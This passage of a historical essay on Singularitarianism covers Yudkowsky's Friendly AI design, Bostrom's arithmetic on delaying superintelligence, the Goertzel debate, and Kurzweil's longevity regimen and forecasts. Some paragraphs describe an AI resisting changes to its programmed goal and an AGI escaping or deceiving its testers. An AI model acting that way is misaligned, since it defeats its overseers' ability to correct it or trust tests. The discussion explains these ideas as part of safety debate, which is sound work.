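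Both cases have a gap. In the first, a mind might know what is right and not want to do it. The second works only if people's objection to dying doesn't matter, since even people who think that nothing is objectively right still object to dying. A reader on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the posts first appeared, made a similar point about *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's essay on his first doubts. The reader asked what life was supposed to be meaningful to, if not to people who want things.

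The second case also required Yudkowsky to write instructions, because he expected an AI that found no objective morality to keep following its programmers. In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length design for a benevolent machine. He argued that people who fear AI tend to imagine a human mind inside it. Humans resent their masters and seize power because this helped their ancestors leave descendants, and an AI would have no such history. He therefore wanted to build a machine without hostility, rather than restrain a hostile one with rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

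The AI would have a single ultimate goal, Friendliness, and would pursue everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to that goal. But the programmers will probably describe the goal wrongly. Suppose they tell an AI that Friendliness means curing disease, and then find that it plans to operate on patients who have refused. If curing disease is the AI's ultimate goal, it has a reason to stop them from changing that goal, because afterwards it would cure fewer people. Yudkowsky's AI would instead treat the description as a guess at what the programmers meant, and their objection as new evidence of what they meant. It would treat its own code in the same way, recognising that a programmer's typing error was not part of the intended design.

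Yudkowsky later disowned the book along with everything else he had written in those years. One weakness of the design is that it presupposes much of what he wanted it to produce, because an AI will accept a correction as evidence only if it already has roughly the right idea of what its programmers are trying to convey. The book's explanation of how to give the AI that idea was in prose, without mathematics that anyone could check. In 2008 a reader who signed himself Caledonian was still asking for a formal definition of "Friendly". Yudkowsky put more blame on his own attitude. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a problem, he did not believe, emotionally, that he could fail to solve it.

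### The decision to stop

He broke with his earlier views when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and asked what would have happened if anyone had carried them out. By then he better understood optimisation, the way a system steers the world towards whatever its goal specifies, and he concluded that the proposals would have killed everyone. He thought it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world, since he had no code to run. But he refused to take comfort in that, because he had intended to write the code and run it.

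Until then he had thought of the future as indestructible. He believed that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but that if humanity survived, the singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but does not wear a seat belt. In late 2002 he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he meant well, followed the rules of science and ran the best project in the field.

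This undercut an argument he had often used himself, that a team which delays to work on safety will lose to a team that doesn't care. The argument is good only if the careful team would succeed, because if both teams would build something lethal, it doesn't matter which finishes first. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, thought the argument was sometimes valid, since a project may have to accept some risk to beat a more reckless rival. But he thought people applied it in a biased way.

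Yudkowsky also lost status by stopping. By his account, other AI researchers respected people who had code or were ready to write it once funded, but hardly recognised people who intended to build an AI and were still working out how. He had absorbed this attitude himself, and thought it had done more to keep him going than his enthusiasm for the singularity.

In a message of 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year to get started. Nobody was offering that, and computers kept getting faster, so he stayed with AI. But he now put safety first, and would go ahead only when he knew positively that it was safe.

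Another reader, Alex U, asked whether the same reasoning would justify delaying any technology until somebody had proved it completely safe, since even the water wheel might lead to our downfall. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* doesn't answer this, because it gives no way to compare the harm a delay does with the risk it removes. An Oxford philosopher who did not write as a Singularitarian had already made an argument with figures for both.

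### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of delay, which he made far larger than Yudkowsky ever had. Yudkowsky had counted the 150,000 people who die each day. Nick Bostrom counted the people who could exist if humanity colonised the local supercluster of galaxies, and who will never live because the stars there are burning unused. He estimated that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that such computers could run at once is

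10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives are lost for every century of delay. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second. Bostrom wrote 10²⁹, which is roughly three times too high, but the error doesn't matter because he needed only a huge number. He also gave a much more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and about 30 trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay, so his figure of "over ten trillion" is correct.

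Bostrom concluded that safety mattered more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can hope to hasten or delay colonisation only by years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. He claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

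The claim is easy to check. Let *P* be the probability that humanity eventually colonises the supercluster and *T* the time for which it could use the resources there. A delay of *t* years that raises the probability by one percentage point breaks even when

(*P* + 0.01) × (*T* − *t*) = *P* × *T*.

If *T* is a billion years and *P* is 99%, *t* is exactly 10 million years. A longer *T* or a lower *P* makes the acceptable delay longer, so Bostrom's figure is cautious. Bringing colonisation forward by ten years is worth about as much as cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

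According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an effective altruist reference work, writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss that extinction would cause, whereas Bostrom used it in his paper to mean the loss caused by delay.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting a life that might begin in a billion years about as much as the life of someone alive today. He thought a weaker assumption would be enough, as long as some large part of what is good adds up across people and the distant future isn't discounted too heavily. But a Singularitarian could accept everything in "Astronomical Waste" and still be in a hurry, because hurrying can reduce existential risk if another danger is closer, as Yudkowsky had believed nanowar was.

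### Counting only the people now alive

Many people do not think they owe anything to those who will never exist. Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism for them, in which extinction is bad only because it harms actual people. If none of us will live to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a terrible disaster, but on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

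But he thought that some of us might live that long. A singularity or a cure for ageing might arrive within decades, and given how badly people forecast technology, he saw no justification for putting the chance below about 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want both humanity to survive and the people alive now to live until the benefits arrive, so she has to weigh death in a catastrophe against death from old age. Bostrom wrote that she should put more emphasis on speed than other utilitarians do, but left others to calculate the trade-off.

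A simple version assumes, as before, that a superintelligence will either save everyone or kill everyone. A delay of *t* years breaks even when

(cut in extinction risk) × (population) = (deaths per year) × *t*.

Using Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day and today's population of about 8.2 billion, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.67 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by 6.7 points. If the risk is only 5%, a delay of more than about seven and a half years isn't worthwhile even if safety work removes the risk entirely. On the utilitarian view in "Astronomical Waste", a cut of 0.67 points would justify a delay of millions of years.

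This calculation overstates the harm of delay because it assumes that an immediate launch would save everyone who dies during the wait. A launch that goes wrong saves nobody, so the higher the risk today, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting. If the risk is 50%, an immediate launch would save only half of those people on average, and the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay falls to about 0.34 percentage points.

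It leaves out a good deal else:

- It ignores future generations, including the children born during the delay.
- It assumes that a successful superintelligence would end death at once. If medicine took another twenty years to reach everyone, many of the people counted as victims of delay would have died anyway.
- It gives every death the same weight. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, while extinction would kill children too. This matters little if everyone stands to gain a thousand years, and a great deal if they stand to gain ten.
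- It assumes that nothing else is likely to kill everyone in the meantime.
- It is silent about consent. Most of the 8.2 billion have never been asked whether they would take the bet.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the left-hand side. Informed people's estimates of the total risk from superintelligence differ by tens of percentage points, and no one can tell whether a particular year of research has lowered that risk by more or less than two-thirds of a point. But they can argue about which kind of research would lower it most, and on this question people who were trying to build AI opposed Yudkowsky.

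### Goertzel and the case for building first

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to Yudkowsky's approach in the comments on the 2008 post. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to solve Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone else would build one first and Yudkowsky's work would probably not affect the future at all.

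Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI could not be a module added to a finished machine, because the whole machine's purpose was to do the right thing. Legg said this did not address his argument that a small group is unlikely to get there first if it sets itself a harder problem than its rivals and allows itself fewer methods. Another reader replied that in that case "we're all doomed".

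Ben Goertzel made the fullest case for building first in an October 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also published. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008, and for a time Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the same chance, so he fits Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian.

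Goertzel gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI might do so, but denied that anyone had shown it to be likely. He complained that he had found no clear statement of the argument, so he put one together from four premises and answered each.

- *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.* Goertzel found this plausible, but wondered if great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
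- *Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them would soon drift into something with no respect for people.* He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
- *Once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.* He considered such a "hard takeoff" possible, but only after an AI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected the road to that point to be gradual.
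- *A hard takeoff by an AI without a proof of safety would probably destroy us.* He had no firm view of the odds, and expected experiments with early systems to show what they depended on.

The first two answers are weak. The hope that intelligence brings sympathy is close to what Eliezer1997 believed, and Goertzel offered no new evidence for it. Past changes in human values all happened among humans, who share a biology and have to live with each other, so they are little evidence about a machine's values. His third answer is much more important because his whole plan depends on it. People will have time to learn from early systems if AI advances gradually, but not if a takeoff can begin in one of those systems. Goertzel recognised that someone who accepted the Scary Idea would reject his plan for this reason.

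He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. It would rely on present-day physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion like "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and an AI with a realistic amount of computing power would probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to run. He called Yudkowsky's later proposal for the goal itself, "coherent extrapolated volition", great science fiction. Under that proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

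He proposed to build artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot maids, and assistants for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide, knowing far more, whether to go on to superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI than about a takeoff.

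After Goertzel described his project on his blog, one commenter told him that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel suggested that people who held back beneficial AGI out of speculative fears were "killing my grandma". The accusations correspond to the two sides of the break-even sum, but neither man gave a number for his side.

Other readers answered him more calmly. One pointed out that if Goertzel expected his AI to have the right goals before it took off, he was already working on Friendly AI, and the only disagreement was over whether his method would work. Another thought the danger called for more people to work on Friendly AI but did not require anyone to stop building. A third argued that because a superintelligence could have any of countless goals, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it to have ours. This is a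 good reply to Goertzel's demand for an argument, but it does not address his practical point that researchers might learn more about goals from a working system than from theory.

### Bostrom returns to the question

The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the person-affecting case that Bostrom had left open 23 years earlier. It was partly a response to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who by then wanted a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to the paper that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Critics of AI had compared its development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom preferred to compare it to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people already die every day. Using that figure instead of 150,000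 raises the cut in risk needed to offset a year's delay to about 0.76 percentage points.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumed, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

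(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

The more useful model allows people to wait. Before the launch they die at a rate of 1/40 a year, and after a successful one at 1/1,400. Meanwhile safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds

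(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after launch and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Bostrom's formula then gives these waiting times, before any allowance for impatience or for a better quality of life:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
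|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch is usually best if safety improves very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. The model also allows far more risk than most people would accept. If safety improves by 10% a year, its optimal policy is to launch at a 19% chance of killing everyone.

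Bostrom then added complications, none of which changed the general pattern. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the centuries they might gain count for less. The exception is when life after the launch would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin. Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and allowing for this caution lengthens the wait somewhat.

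Bostrom changed the advice more when he dropped the assumption of steady progress. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, he supposed, they would learn very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, before the easy discoveries ran out. On these assumptions, the best time to pause is after someone has built AGI and before anyone deploys it widely, which he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

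This gives Legg and Goertzel's argument a mathematical form but doesn't confirm it, because Bostrom assumed the burst of learning rather than deriving it from evidence. The model also treats the launch as a single event, so an AGI in a laboratory poses no danger until someone decides to release it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, pausing before launch would also be risky.

Another version of the model includes safety tests. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example, has a 30% chance of failing each test. Such tests can tell a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. They still help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, launching early after a run of passes and waiting after failures.

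Bostrom insisted that none of this amounted to a policy, and listed many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He thought the least troublesome pause would be one in which the leading developer used its lead to take extra precautions, though he noted that any such lead was now only a few months.

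Binder (2021) had already found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, so a new safety technique might backfire by lowering the risk just enough for selfish developers to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery comparison as a general argument for speed, then fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. The reply, evidently from Bostrom, was that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might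 be one part of a more complicated ethical view and was worth examining separately. According to a note on the forum version, he had also planned to analyse existential risk, but had put that off to future work that "might never get done".

Another objection was to a footnote in which Bostrom let *x* stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model favours a launch that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reply was that the model calculates only average life expectancy and does not make such a risk acceptable. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the 97% figure cannot be used to decide what to do.

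Other readers welcomed the paper because Bostrom took the interests of living people seriously. He acknowledged that those interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive until a late one, while healthy young people have time to wait for better odds. Häggström, who was 58, was also thinking about his own life expectancy, but he worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65.

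## 2004 to the present: Kurzweil and the effort to live until the singularity

Ray Kurzweil encouraged people who expected a singularity to try to live until it happened, which they could do without writing an AI or funding one. He was 56 in 2004 and predicted the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97. His father had died of heart disease in his fifties, and Kurzweil believed he had inherited the same weakness. With Terry Grossman, a Denver doctor who specialised in anti-ageing medicine, he wrote two books on how to survive until the singularity, *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) and *Transcend* (2009). He described the singularity he expected in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

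### What Kurzweil asked of a Singularitarian

Kurzweil called himself a Singularitarian and titled the seventh chapter of the 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks about what the singularity means for their own life, without requiring that they work for it. He described the views in the chapter as a personal philosophy, and agreed with Max More that the world did not need another dogma.

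Even so, he expected the thinking to change how people lived. They would see death as a tragedy rather than accept it as natural, because a person is a pattern of knowledge that nobody can yet back up. They would take supplements and medicines before they fell ill, because he thought something was already wrong with them, as human bodies run on outdated genetic programs. They would make plans that relied on technology five, ten or twenty years away, as he did when he designed his inventions.

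Kurzweil also thought that people would merge with their machines. *The Prophet*, a New Republic profile of him, treats this as his signature idea and contrasts it with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that has shaped most people's picture of AI. Someone who expects to become part of the superintelligence has less reason to fear it. Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI's goals in advance, while Kurzweil thought the best protection was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, because AI would develop within that society and reflect its values.

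Kurzweil also differed from Yudkowsky about the date of the singularity, which Yudkowsky had tried to bring forward. Kurzweil thought the overall pace of technology was almost impossible to change, and pointed out that two world wars had not affected it at all. If he was right, it made more sense for readers to concentrate on living until the singularity, since they could do little about when it came.

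Max More worried that this attitude would make people passive. Kurzweil said he disliked "passive Singularitarianism" too, because technology could still go badly wrong and because regulators who delayed a new treatment could cause many deaths. Kurzweil himself was a director of the Singularity Institute, as Scientific American noted, and in 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering at the invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. He therefore fits the activist definition as well as his own, although most of his readers would fit only the latter.

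For an individual reader, the chance of benefiting from the singularity is roughly

(chance of living until it comes) × (chance that it comes) × (chance that it goes well).

If each of these is 50%, the result is 12.5%. A health programme that raises the first to 60% raises the result to 15%. Safety research that raises the last to 60% helps the reader just as much, and also helps everyone else. Kurzweil put his effort into the first because he considered the second almost certain and was optimistic about the third. A reader who thinks that superintelligence will probably kill everyone can improve the result very little through a health programme.

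A reader's chance of living to 2045 also depends on age. If Anna, the nurse who took up running after reading Kurzweil, was 30 in 2006, she will be 69 in 2045 and has a good chance of living that long with ordinary medicine. People of Kurzweil's generation would have to live into their nineties. He thought most baby boomers would die too early because they did not know they could do anything to prevent it.

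### Three bridges and 250 pills

Kurzweil and Grossman described three bridges to a much longer life. The first is existing medical knowledge, which people should apply aggressively to slow ageing and prevent heart disease, cancer, diabetes and stroke. It has to keep them healthy until the second bridge, biotechnology, can change their genes and regrow their organs. Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s. It then has to keep people alive for about another decade, until the third bridge, microscopic robots, can travel through the blood and repair the body from inside.

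Nobody has to cure ageing for this plan to work, at least at first. Suppose a person has *L* years left and medicine adds *g* years to that figure every year. Each year uses up one year and gives back *g*, so the person will last

*L* ÷ (1 − *g*) years.

Someone with 30 years left to live would live 40 more if medicine added three months to life expectancy each year, and 300 more if it added nine-tenths of a year. If it added a full year every year, they would never run out of years. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey called this point "longevity escape velocity". The calculation assumes a known number of remaining years, whereas people die at unpredictable ages, but it shows why Kurzweil cared so much about living a few extra years, since medicine might reach that point during them.

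The first bridge took a lot of his time. In the 2005 book he reported taking 250 supplement pills a day and having half a dozen intravenous treatments a week. According to Science-Based Medicine, he spent one day a week at a clinic for intravenous vitamins, acupuncture and chelation, which uses drugs to remove metals from the body. A day a week adds up to nearly three years over two decades, so the visits would have to lengthen his life by about that much to make up for the time.

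Kurzweil's pills included antioxidants such as coenzyme Q10, grape-seed extract and bilberry extract, according to a Scientific American column on *Fantastic Voyage*. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Not Dying to See the Singularity* (2015), in which a young physician reviewed the regimen, also lists omega-3 fats, green tea, red yeast rice, large amounts of alkaline water, and regular blood donation to remove excess iron. Kurzweil measured dozens of substances in his blood, hair and saliva, and adjusted the programme to the results. He considered it conservative, and avoided human growth hormone because he thought it was unproven or risky.

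*Transcend* asked less of its readers. By the account in Publishers Weekly's *Transcend*, it covers nine areas:

- talking with a doctor
- relaxation
- health assessment
- nutrition
- supplements
- eating fewer calories
- exercise
- new technologies
- detoxification

The reviewer found much of the advice familiar but practical, including one to five cups of green tea a day and a recipe for ginger turkey burgers. Readers were supposed to aim to live another 20 or so years, until about 2029.

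### Whether the regimen works

Kurzweil's main evidence was his own health. Doctors had diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes in his thirties, and the conventional treatment made it worse. He devised his own programme from the medical literature, and in 2005 he reported no sign of the disease. His total cholesterol had fallen from the high 200s to 130, and his HDL, the "good" cholesterol, had risen from below 30 to 55. Tests of his lung capacity, reaction time, memory and senses put his biological age at about 38 when he was 40, and at 40 when he was 56.

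Kurzweil's cholesterol and diabetes results are impressive, but they don't prove that the 250 pills were responsible. He changed his diet, exercise and supplements together, and nobody compared him with a similar man who changed only his diet and exercise. Red yeast rice contains a statin, the standard type of cholesterol-lowering drug, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's reviewer singled it out as dependable. Diet, exercise and one effective drug might account for most of the improvement.

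Kurzweil's measured biological age is weaker evidence, because he took the test at the clinic of his co-author, Grossman, and acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how to measure biological age. The fact that he was still giving talks at 76 doesn't prove much either, because most American men who reach 56 also reach 76.

Trials of the individual measures have had mixed results. The same reviewer, who had studied vitamin D at medical school, wrote that clinical trials had shown it to be useful only for preventing falls in the elderly and slightly reducing deaths from all causes. Someone trying to live until the next bridge would welcome even a slight reduction, but it would get few additional people to 2045.

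Some of Kurzweil and Grossman's advice may be harmful. SkepDoc's *A book review of three books on longevity* criticises them for recommending high doses of beta-carotene, which The Medical Letter, a journal that evaluates drugs, advises everyone not to take. Large trials in the 1990s had found more lung cancer among smokers who took it. The review also dismisses alkaline water, which even the website of Andrew Weil, an alternative-medicine writer, called bogus.

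SkepDoc's most serious question was how the supplements might interact. Trials usually test one substance at a time. Fifty substances make 1,225 possible pairs, and 250 make 31,125, without counting larger combinations. No one has tested more than a small fraction of them. SkepDoc thought following the advice might be like being a guinea pig in an uncontrolled experiment. Kurzweil said he and Grossman had researched every therapy he used for safety and efficacy, but they could not have found studies of a combination that only he was taking.

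### Cryonics and the copying problem

Kurzweil intends to have his body frozen if he dies too soon. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, he says that dying before 2029 "would be a setback". He would leave instructions for future machines to bring a version of him back to life by scanning his frozen corpse and going through his belongings.

Kurzweil wants to do something similar for his father, and has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. An AI would combine these with DNA from the grave and with memories that microscopic robots would collect from Kurzweil's brain. The resulting program would talk and react as his father did. Nobody knows how to read memories out of a living brain. Even if somebody did, the boxes and other people's recollections would hold only a small part of what his father knew and felt, and the rest would have to be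 made up.

Cryonics preserves the brain itself, so it might save far more of the person. But in the 2005 book Kurzweil questioned whether it would save *him*. Suppose someone scans him while he is asleep and builds a perfect copy, which remembers being Ray Kurzweil and behaves exactly as he does. If the technicians then tell the original that they no longer need his old body, he will object. The copy is therefore someone else, whom Kurzweil called "Ray 2". Many proposals for reviving a frozen person would rebuild them out of new materials, and he concluded that the person who woke up would also be Ray 2.

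He then complicated the problem by imagining surgeons replacing his brain with artificial equivalents, one tiny part at a time. He would still be there after each replacement, but by the end nothing of the original would be left, and the result would be the same as the copy. So either gradual replacement also kills him, or the copy was Kurzweil after all. Yet the body replaces most of its own material all the time, and nobody thinks that this kills them. Kurzweil did not claim to have solved the puzzle, but he continued to believe that he was essentially a pattern that lasts through time.

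A person who shares this belief can treat cryonics as a reasonable gamble, since a frozen brain may still contain the pattern. But anyone who accepts the argument about the sleeping man should expect cryonics to benefit their friends more than themselves, because the friends would get back somebody just like the person they lost.

Cryonics also affects the argument for hurrying. Yudkowsky and Bostrom counted everyone who dies before the singularity as a life lost to delay, but a person who is frozen and later revived has only lost time. If cryonics worked half the time and everybody signed up, each year of delay would lead to half as many permanent deaths. Very few people sign up, so in practice the number hardly changes, but someone who has signed up has less personal reason to hurry.

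### Singularity University

In 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions. Google, the software company Autodesk and other Silicon Valley firms provided funding. The university opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It aimed to prepare future leaders for accelerating change, and it invited technology experts and entrepreneurs to exchange ideas and apply fast-improving technologies to what it called humanity's grand challenges.

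Singularity University encouraged people to tackle the world's problems right away, using technologies that were getting cheaper every year, whereas the early Singularitarians had planned to leave such problems until after the singularity. A founder who used cheap sensors to improve farming would have been a model student there without doing anything to bring about superintelligence.

The courses depended on Kurzweil's general claim that technology improves exponentially, not on his prediction for 2045. A company could act on the general claim even if its managers had no interest in living forever. This probably helps explain why large firms would pay for something with "Singularity" in its name when few people wanted to be called Singularitarians.

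### What happened to the forecasts

Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress speeds up because people use their existing tools to make better ones. The car came about five thousand years after the horse-drawn cart, and people reached the Moon less than a century later. He plotted milestones like these, from the first living cells to the computer, and found that the gaps between them shrank steadily. He found the same pattern in lists of milestones from fifteen other sources. He calculated that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000.

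*Machines of Loving Grace* offers a simpler explanation of the chart. People know much more about recent history than about the distant past, so any list of important events will be crowded near the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, germ theory and the railway, none of which fits the curve, and most of his biological milestones are steps in the evolution of humans. Using fifteen other lists does not correct the problem if they share the same bias toward recent events.

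That objection is strong against the chart but weaker against his forecasts about computers, for which he had better data. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold, doubling roughly every two years. The same chapter cites a 2020 finding by economists at Stanford and MIT that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and it concludes that returns were diminishing. Kurzweil had allowed for part of this, since he expected a successful industry to attract more money and use it to grow faster. He also expected progress in ordinary chips to slow by about 2020 and another technology to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. The earlier trend is not enough to establish whether or when that will happen.

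His record on particular dates is better for computers than for bodies:

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 1990 | 2000 | Correct: it happened in 1997 |
| Drones are commonplace in war | 1999 | 2009 | Correct |
| The biotechnology revolution reaches its peak | 2005 | 2010s | No treatment reverses human ageing |
| Microscopic robots scan the brain from inside | 2005 | 2020s | Not yet |
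| Technology returns Kurzweil to a biological age of 40 | 2009 | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI can do everything a human can | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| A diligent person gains a year of life expectancy every year | 2024 | 2029 | Open |
| The singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. Such a score depends heavily on who judges the predictions and how many of them were easy. The table includes only a few of his best-known forecasts, too few to calculate a better score from.

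Kurzweil's failed claim of 2009 is particularly awkward because it was fairly modest by his standards. His own tests had put his biological age at 40 in 2004, so he needed only to return to that age by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that this does not seem to have worked out. He declined an interview for the book.

Other hopes for the second bridge were not fulfilled either. In 2005 Kurzweil reported that de Grey expected to see properly rejuvenated mice within ten years and treatments for people five to ten years later, by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil also called torcetrapib, Pfizer's drug for raising HDL cholesterol, exciting. Pfizer abandoned it in December 2006, after a large trial in which more patients died with the drug than without it.

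The difference may arise partly because results take longer to test in medicine than in computing. A chip designer can measure a new chip as soon as it leaves the factory, but a doctor who wants to know if a drug makes people live longer has to wait for years. The neuroscientist David Linden accused Kurzweil of confusing biological data with biological insight. He argued that the cost of reading a genome had fallen exponentially, while the understanding of what genes do had grown slowly. Kurzweil could answer that a sufficiently capable AI would supply the insight, but this makes his longevity forecast depend on his AI forecast. Even an AI that found the right treatment immediately would have to test it on people, unless it could simulate a human body well enough to replace the trials.

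Kurzweil has kept to his predicted dates. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book, he repeated that AI would reach the human level by 2029, a prediction that looks much less eccentric now than it did in 1999. The sequel came out in June 2024, though his website's page for the first book's fifteenth anniversary had announced it for 2022. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he said that diligent people would also reach longevity escape velocity by 2029. When someone asked if anyone in the audience would live to 500, he said "Absolutely", as long as they were alive in five years.

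A cure for ageing alone would not guarantee that everyone in the audience reached 500. Even at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which Bostrom used in his model, only about 70% of them would survive another 500 years, and the rest would die of accidents, violence and disease. For everyone to live that long, medicine and safety would have to keep improving long after 2029.

### The comparison with religion

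"Rapture for nerds" is the best-known joke about the singularity, and people usually credit the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod with it. In the Rapture, as some American evangelicals understand it, Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. *Waiting for the Rapture* introduced IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue on the singularity, in which the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the longing for transcendence understandable but thought scientists and engineers should be working on poverty, disease and climate change.

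This criticism claims that the story of the singularity resembles religious stories, that people believe it because it meets the same needs as religion, and that it is false. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept the first without accepting the others.

Several writers have compared Kurzweil's ideas to religious ones. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and the author of *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), traces the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He adds that people in other cultures, such as Japan, often think about robots differently. The historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought the universe was developing towards pure mind, and in *Appendix L* describes both men as seeing humanity as the agent that would liberate it. In a passage that Powell's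 published, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote that books about the singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

Kurzweil did little to discourage the comparison with religion. In a dialogue with Bill Gates in the 2005 chapter, he says that "we need a new religion". When Gates asks if it has a God, Kurzweil replies, "Not yet, but there will be." He means that intelligence will spread until the whole universe wakes up.

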